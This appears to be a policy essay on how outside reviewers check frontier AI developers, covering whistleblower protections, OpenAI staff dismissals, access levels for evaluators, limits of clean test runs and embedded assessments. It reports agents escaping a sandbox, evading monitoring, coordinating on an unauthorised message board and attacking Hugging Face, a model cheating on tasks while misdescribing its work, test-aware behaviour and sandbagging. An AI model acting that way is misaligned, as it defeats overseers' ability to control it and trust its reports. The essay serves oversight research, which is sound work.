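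Even a neutral employee sees only part of what happens at a company. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI apparently did not find out until several days later, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office. If a reviewer had asked an honest employee during those days, the employee would have said that nothing was wrong.

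Insiders also fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that other safety researchers had probably resigned because they shared his belief that the company wasn't ready for human-level AI. He acknowledged he could not speak for all of them. He was better placed to describe the "chilling effect" he saw on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks.

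Fear of dismissal affects who speaks, so silence from current staff is weak evidence that they are satisfied. If only former employees talk, reviewers hear from the people with the least to lose, whose knowledge may be out of date.

### Going to the board, a regulator or the public

Reporting a problem internally is the quickest way to get it fixed, since the people who receive the report can act on it, but it can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo about security with the board after a major security incident. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says that human resources gave him a formal warning for this, and that the company later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported a different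 reason, citing a person with knowledge of the matter. A reviewer can't tell from these accounts which reason was decisive.

Reviewers can learn from internal reports without knowing who made them. They can ask how many safety concerns staff raised in the past year, what each was about, and how the company resolved it. A large company with no reports may have a problem with its reporting system.

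A regulator can impose conditions, which an evaluator or a journalist cannot. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes an open letter in which former OpenAI employees and independent experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. The attorneys general eventually allowed a restructuring but obtained 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. The attorneys general might have demanded this requirement without the letter.

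Open letters are better evidence of opinion than of fact. After the Hugging Face break-in, over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. It would be hard to dismiss that many signatories as a few people with grievances. But a letter that a thousand people can sign is unlikely to describe a particular failed test in detail, so a reviewer would still have to ask the signatories what they had seen.

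### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Some former employees have been unable to speak because of agreements they signed. A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, whereas a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

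Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the clause about equity and said that the company had never enforced it. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promise. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had nothing to criticise or because they could not afford to lose their equity.

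In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

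A company could reasonably object that an employee might wrongly conclude that the other channels had failed, and publish something dangerous. The signatories replied that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee could therefore believe a model was dangerous without having any illegal activity to report.

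### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars the developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. It also bars contracts that would prevent such a report. At the federal level, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee that deals with labour.

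| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A security flaw that could let someone steal advanced AI, a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
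| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Federal regulators or law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company who can investigate |
| What it leaves out | Contractors, most other staff, and disclosures to the press or an outside evaluator | Disclosures to the press or an outside evaluator |

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger with reasonable cause to believe it exists, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

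The threshold for danger is high. A catastrophic risk roughly means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee's concern that a chatbot was making some users delusional would probably not meet it. These provisions do not protect the contractors who rate a model's answers. Older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to a public agency or a manager.

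SB 53's list of recipients does not include evaluators such as METR. The law could therefore protect an employee who tells the attorney general about a dangerous test result, but not one who tells the evaluator the company had asked to review it. A developer could fix this by promising in writing not to retaliate against staff for answering an evaluator's questions honestly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

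The risk of talking to evaluators became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent inquiry.

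ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

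The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, denying that they had leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news outlet, or done anything wrong in their contact with METR. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

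Wang gave a different account. OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it but it never did. If so, the episode is also a small example of a company's practice differing from its rules.

The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, since someone can break a rule about information and also annoy their employer by talking to evaluators. The important question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed them for the same breaches if METR had not been involved. Answering it would take the text of the policies, the disputed messages, and examples of how the company treated similar breaches by other staff, none of which OpenAI has published. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but it could still give the three a written explanation.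 METR, which could say what it received, declined to comment on the dismissals.

The three dismissed staff feared in their letter that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI didn't end that work. In November METR was one of four organisations that joined the company's pilot of embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company. The three also said the dismissals had frightened other staff, which is harder to judge. Even justified dismissals can have that effect, because colleagues who don't know which rule someone broke may avoid evaluators altogether.

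### Staff conversations in OpenAI's pilot

Talking to evaluators could be safer for insiders than talking to the press, because the company has agreed to the review. METR interviewed Anthropic staff for its 2025 review, and Charnock and colleagues recommend giving embedded evaluators employee-like access to people as well as to systems and documents. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators such access at OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the pilot and listed employee discussions and attestation among its protocols.

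Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, says its assessors can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't report a near miss to Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved that person.

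Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such conditions publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

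The attestation rule helps guard against mistakes, such as an engineer misremembering a date or repeating a rumour, and it makes the company responsible for what it confirms. But it lets OpenAI block the publication of facts that only its staff know, such as an objection someone raised in a meeting without minutes. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a useful safeguard, though readers may not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

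Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also objected that none of the assessors could read what staff were saying to one another on the company's internal Slack. Transluce, another participant, likewise states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

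OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. This answers part of the objection, since assessors can ask for an employee they know of. It doesn't help employees whom the assessors have never heard of, or who don't want the company to know about the conversation, and those employees may have the most to tell. OpenAI could keep the attestation rule and still let any employee speak to assessors privately.

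### Checking an insider's account without exposing the source

Suppose an employee tells a reviewer that the system monitoring a company's AI agents was off for nine days in March. The reviewer has to find out whether this is true without letting the company work out who said it.

The employee should first speak to a lawyer, because legal protection may depend on whom they tell. The interview should take place away from the developer's premises and equipment. Transluce's staff, for example, will use on-site devices that OpenAI provides, which would be a bad place for confidential interview notes. Only the interviewer needs to know the employee's name. The notes should separate what the employee saw from what they heard or inferred, and record roughly how many other people know each fact. If only three people knew about an outage, for instance, asking about it directly could expose the source.

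The reviewer can then work out what the records should show. If the monitoring was off, they should show nine days in March when the agents were active but generated no alerts. The reviewer asks for the alert and activity logs of every monitoring system from January to June, without mentioning March. This works best if reviewers make equally broad requests in every review, including those with no inside source, so that the laboratory can't tell from a request who has talked.

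If the logs show the gap, the reviewer can publish the finding from the logs alone, without mentioning the employee. Under Apollo's terms, the finding would count as independently established, so it would not need OpenAI's attestation. If the logs show no gap, the employee may have been mistaken or the logs may be incomplete. The reviewer can compare the logs with a second set of records, such as the bills for running the monitoring system.

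When no records exist, the reviewer can interview a dozen people in relevant jobs and ask them all the same questions, so that the source doesn't stand out. Two people's accounts of an outage, for example, would corroborate each other if each person noticed it separately, but if both heard about it at the same meeting, their accounts would confirm only what someone said there.

The developer should have a chance to respond before publication. The reviewer can put the question in their own words and send it with the review's other queries. The employee should check the draft for details that could identify them. For example, "nine days in March" might become "more than a week in the first half of the year". The employee can ask for such changes but should not control the conclusion.

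If the only evidence is one employee's word, the reviewer can publish it as an unconfirmed account, but should leave it out if it could identify the employee. The employee can still decide, with a lawyer's advice, whether to take it to the attorney general.

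## Choosing how much access to a model reviewers need

Logs and interviews show how a company runs its models. To find out what a model can do, or how often it misbehaves, reviewers have to test it. Reviewers who can train the model further and look at the calculations inside can run more kinds of tests than those who can only ask it questions. Deeper access can reveal problems that questions alone would miss. But it also gives reviewers more that they could leak, and some claims can be checked without it.

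### How the idea developed

In 2022 Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, proposed structured access, a middle course between publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone copy and alter the model, and keeping it private. According to Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Shevlane wanted people to have "a controlled interaction" with a model that prevents them from using it harmfully and from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. Commercial services work roughly this way. The model stays on the developer's computers, and customers reach it through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it inputs.

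That suits customers better than researchers. Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied models the researchers had internal access to, compared with only one of the 18 academic papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they could do. Missing information also misled researchers. One author attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human ratings, then learned after publication that the model had apparently never been trained that way.

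Many of the tests people ran in 2023 only required sending a model questions, but the people Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought the field needed to move beyond those tests. Bucknall and Trager therefore proposed a "research API" that would let trusted researchers learn more about how the developer trained the model, keep using old versions after new ones came out, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

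*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that black-box testers can easily miss a failure with an unusual trigger, because a model can receive so many different inputs that they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, so if a chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the model or a filter in front of it refused. And a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

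Casper and colleagues also described a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which reviewers can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy its weights. They showed that access to a model's internals allows many more kinds of test. There is now also some evidence on how much more those tests find.

Developers were slow to respond. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on developers' discretion. That has begun to change for a few organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company started giving METR employee-like access in October. In OpenAI's November pilot, METR will test checkpoints from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse internals. Mowshowitz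 thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since the main audience for it is OpenAI's own researchers.

### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in practical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They divide access into three aspects: what reviewers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

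| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with reasoning records, checkpoints, a version that does not refuse requests, and the option to turn filters off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, and how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities of those words, and the filters' responses | Adds settings for tools and data, and a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
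| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

**AL1** gives reviewers far more than a customer gets, even though its model access counts as black-box. If the model refuses to help a customer with a dangerous experiment, the customer can't tell whether it could have helped. Reviewers can put the same request to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, so they are less likely to mistake a refusal for inability. They can also run the same attack with the filters on and off to see how much the filters stop.

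After a clean result at AL1, reviewers can say that the model showed no dangerous ability under the prompts they tried. Charnock and colleagues regard this as basic assurance, suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

**AL2** adds fine-tuning, which can reveal abilities that prompting misses. A model may be able to do a task but present its answer badly, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). If brief training on worked examples makes it succeed, the earlier failure understated its ability. Fine-tuning also tests how durable the safeguards are. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

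Seeing a model's word probabilities also makes reviewers less likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of beginning its answer to some request with "Yes" when it should refuse. Reviewers who see only the answers would probably need thousands of attempts to notice, but with the probabilities they could read that chance directly after one attempt.

Reviewers who find no sign of the ability at AL2 can make a stronger claim, that the model did not show it even after a serious attempt to draw it out. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for models much more capable than their predecessors, and consider it "clearly within reach" for developers. That seems right, since companies had already offered fine-tuning, word probabilities and some control over sampling at various times.

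**AL3** is mainly for finding problems that might be hidden in a model. Gradients let reviewers calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. Reviewers can also alter the activations directly, or train a small program called a probe to recognise patterns in them, such as one that accompanies lying. These methods can uncover a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The full test reports guard against selective reporting.

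If reviewers find no sign of a problem at AL3, they can say that they also searched the model's internals for it. They still can't rule it out, because the tools for interpreting internals are immature. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Most of the evidence for the benefits of white-box access came from models whose weights were public.

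Reviewers have often had less access than even AL1 provides. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the code. In a week, they can run tests they already have but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But during a longer review, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version quite different from the one the reviewers tested.

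The three aspects can only partly make up for one another. Word probabilities save time because reviewers need fewer samples. But a full description of the training data is a poor substitute for the model's internals when reviewers are searching for a backdoor, and those with only a few days wouldn't have time to read it anyway.

The levels also leave out records of how customers use a model, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for evaluating dangerous capabilities. A panel asking whether a chatbot makes people lonelier would learn more from those records than from the model's gradients.

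### How much deeper access helps

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained automated auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power, then compared their results on three auditing tasks.

One task was to estimate how differently a simple model treats two groups of people. Asking more questions cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for the larger auditors, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the unfairness is in the outputs, so reviewers can measure it if they see enough of them.

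Another task was to catch a dishonest developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest and dishonest responses. Auditors who saw only the model's final decisions scored about 0.5 however much data they had. With full access to the model's internals, the average score rose to just under 0.7.

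The last task was to detect lies by four language models with public weights. Auditors who had 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals scored 0.90 on average. Those with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Access to more layers improved scores very little.

However, these auditors had been trained on models instructed to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested full-access auditors on other types of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one type it was close to chance. More training data often made this worse. A reviewer with access to a model's internals could therefore use a detector that did very well in tests and still miss the kind of lie that matters.

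Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not. This is good evidence that access can be decisive, though the experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed compared with the data.

These results support asking for internal access when a claim is about deception or honest cooperation with the audit. They give much less reason to insist on it when a claim is about average treatment, where money for more queries would help more.

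### What a clean run of tests can show

Reviewers often report that they ran many trials and saw no failures. Even if they did everything well, the number of trials limits what they can conclude from this.

If the true chance of failure on each trial is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Reviewers usually want a bound that would hold 95 per cent of the time, so they look for the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures would be only 5 per cent. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

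After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. After 30,000, it is about 0.01 per cent. If people use the model a million times a day, this bound still allows about 100 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, reviewers would need 3 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent and representative. If reviewers ask 300 questions 100 times each, and the model tends to answer the same question the same way, they have closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000. Ordinary questions are a poor test of how the model responds to determined attackers, who search for the rare input that works.

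A worse problem arises when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. The calculation then limits how often the model fails in testing, but not how often it fails in use. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of the trials and never fails in those. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials are informative, so the bound rises to 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every trial, none is informative and the bound is 100 per cent, however many such trials are run.

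A model may behave better when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut, run with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 did so in 57 and 53 per cent. The result is tentative because it comes from one environment and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked as the most telling of those in an earlier post. But a reviewer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would have seen about a fifth as many shortcuts as one who tested it without.

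Other developers' models can recognise tests too. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

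### Finding out whether a model recognises tests

Black-box access is enough for a comparison like peralice's, which presents the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. But reviewers can only vary clues they have thought of. With the reasoning records in AL1, they can also look for places where the model mentions being tested. Finding no such mention is less informative than finding one, because some unreleased models have reportedly hidden their reasoning.

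With access to checkpoints, reviewers can also compare when a failure disappears with when the model starts to mention tests. If both happen at the same point in training, reviewers should suspect that the model has learned to behave well when it recognizes a test. If the failure disappears much earlier, better training is a more likely explanation.

At AL3, reviewers could intervene in the model itself. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes concept erasure, which removes a chosen concept from a model's internal calculations to see how its behaviour changes. Reviewers could try to remove whatever represents "this is a test". If failures then appeared, the earlier clean results would be much less reassuring. Reviewers would also need to remove an unrelated concept for comparison, because interfering with a model can itself cause failures.

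Records of real use avoid the problem of building a convincing test. Reviewers could measure how often the model fails in a random sample of actual tasks and compare that with its failure rate under test. For an unreleased model, they could use records of the developer's own staff using it. Someone still has to notice the failures. When peralice first skimmed Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the flags looked like mistakes by the automated grader, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

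### The risks of wider access

Each step up in access gives reviewers more they could leak or misuse. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Activations and gradients may let a skilled attacker reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. A malicious reviewer could ask a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest reviewer who works with several developers may carry know-how from one to another.

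Giving reviewers access also takes time from the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. Those who know how to do this securely may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each review and using standard terms, so that the parties don't have to negotiate everything each time.

Tests can also cause harm. After agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations acted against real people, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused the highest-risk ones. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its work. An evaluator that asks for a model without safeguards should be able to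 show that it has taken similar precautions.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks of leaks and lost staff time with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a visitor does, and rules that split sensitive tasks between people. This is convincing for AL2 but more of a forecast for AL3, since nobody had yet tried white-box access on a closed model when they wrote.

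### Which secure tools exist

**Research interfaces** are only partly available. Developers have sometimes offered fine-tuning, word probabilities and control over sampling through their ordinary APIs. An interface that lets vetted outsiders run any analysis on a frontier model's internals, without copying the weights, is still mostly a proposal. It would be especially useful to universities and small research groups, which are unlikely to be invited to work inside a developer.

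**Secure rooms** for on-site evaluation now exist. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By November 2026, the protocols for OpenAI's pilot included a secure, on-site environment. In their later paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that working inside a company can allow deeper access under stronger security. But working on site doesn't guarantee access to the relevant model. Goyal and colleagues point out that when METR's researchers were at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they couldn't query the main model involved.

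**Privacy-preserving computation** is the least ready. One version uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that can run a test while hiding the weights from reviewers and the questions from the developer, who then couldn't train on them. Another version uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that the model under review produced an answer from the auditor's input, which would prevent the kind of cheating that Goyal and colleagues studied.

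Researchers have built working versions of these tools, but in January Charnock and colleagues judged that the tools needed to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still required everyone involved to be online at the same time. If a supervised room would do, a developer shouldn't delay a review to wait for these tools.

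### Asking for the right amount

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends giving each evaluator only the access their work requires, and only for as long as the work lasts. It also warns against letting security concerns block safety-critical tests. Reviewers can apply both principles by asking which undetected problem would change the decision if found, then requesting the least access that would probably reveal it.

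For the claim about biological weapons, microbiologists would need to see what a helpful-only version produces, and a technical colleague would need to fine-tune it. Neither would need to copy the weights. If the developer's case depended on the model not sandbagging, the technical colleague should also ask for its activations. The panel's lay members wouldn't need to use the model to help decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they would need to know how many trials the others had run and with what access. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. With each finding, the panel should therefore publish what access it had and what it requested but didn't get.

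## Placing evaluators inside a company

Even with complete access to a model, a reviewer learns little about how the developer uses it, such as which computers it can reach, what staff ask it to do and who reads the alerts. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents, can examine both the model and these arrangements. METR carried out the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to host embedded evaluators, though on quite different terms.

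### What outside testing misses

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API before its release. METR had good access by the standards of outside testing. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, a version without the usual guardrails, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR found that Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. But because METR was watching Sol work on METR's own tasks, it could not see whether OpenAI's staff would notice similar cheating in the company's own work.

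In July, agents running on OpenAI's internal models escaped the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) where the company was testing them, evaded its monitoring, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

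More thorough testing of a finished model would not have prevented this. Apollo Research points out that the incident happened much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually receive a model. It also depended on OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring, which an evaluator running the same models on its own computers would not have tested.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic found several cases in its own cybersecurity tests. Charnock and colleagues cite an August report that one of Meta's models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems.

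A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. Charnock and colleagues doubt this would work well, because evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and the original changes all the time as staff give models new tools and permissions. Keeping the copy up to date might be more trouble for the developer than letting evaluators in.

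Some harm could also occur before there is a finished model to test. Apollo's example is a misaligned model that tampers with its successor while the company is using the older model internally. Evaluators who later received the successor would be looking for the effects of tampering done months earlier, without the records of how it was done.

### The first two engagements

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, at least one of which would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

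The pilot showed that the monitoring had weaknesses, which is a useful result for one person's work. It covered only some of the monitoring systems and a narrow range of internal activity, and a single evaluator couldn't show in three weeks that no other weaknesses remained.

In its second engagement, METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its staff worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first proved limited. Remote investigators can ask such questions too, but they usually wait longer for answers when the material is sensitive.

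The investigators reported more serious limits this time. They had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't rerun the episode with one condition changed to see whether the agents would behave differently. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was far too much material for a few people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their account of what the agents in the episode did is therefore probably more reliable than their account of why.

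### The pledges of September 2026

After details of the break-in became public, Dario Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which falls short of a commitment.

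Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged in it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much easier to keep than Altman's, because a company could arguably satisfy it by letting an outside group test a finished model through an API, as OpenAI had already done in June.

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

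### What Anthropic has done since

Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic under an arrangement it announced on 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

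This seems close to what Amodei promised, and the November assessment of Anthropic's research, which METR called "high-access", supports that impression. NPR reported that the assessment's conclusions prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI, and that some people in the field called for new regulation.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. In October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Without repeatable tests, six people with broad access could spend months on whatever looked interesting and produce findings that nobody could compare from one quarter to the next.

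IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, mentions critics of the arrangement who see a potential conflict of interest, point to problems in the financial audit industry and want stronger government oversight. It adds that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, was under pressure to convince investors that safety problems would not be an obstacle. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to be seen hosting evaluators. That doesn't make the access less real, but the company's reasons for granting it could change.

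### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. The table gives the terms that the company and the four organisations described.

| Evaluator | People and time | Question | What it may examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards notice? | In the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
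| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers; length not stated | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct problems? | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Numbers and length not stated | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and what did the company's tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records |
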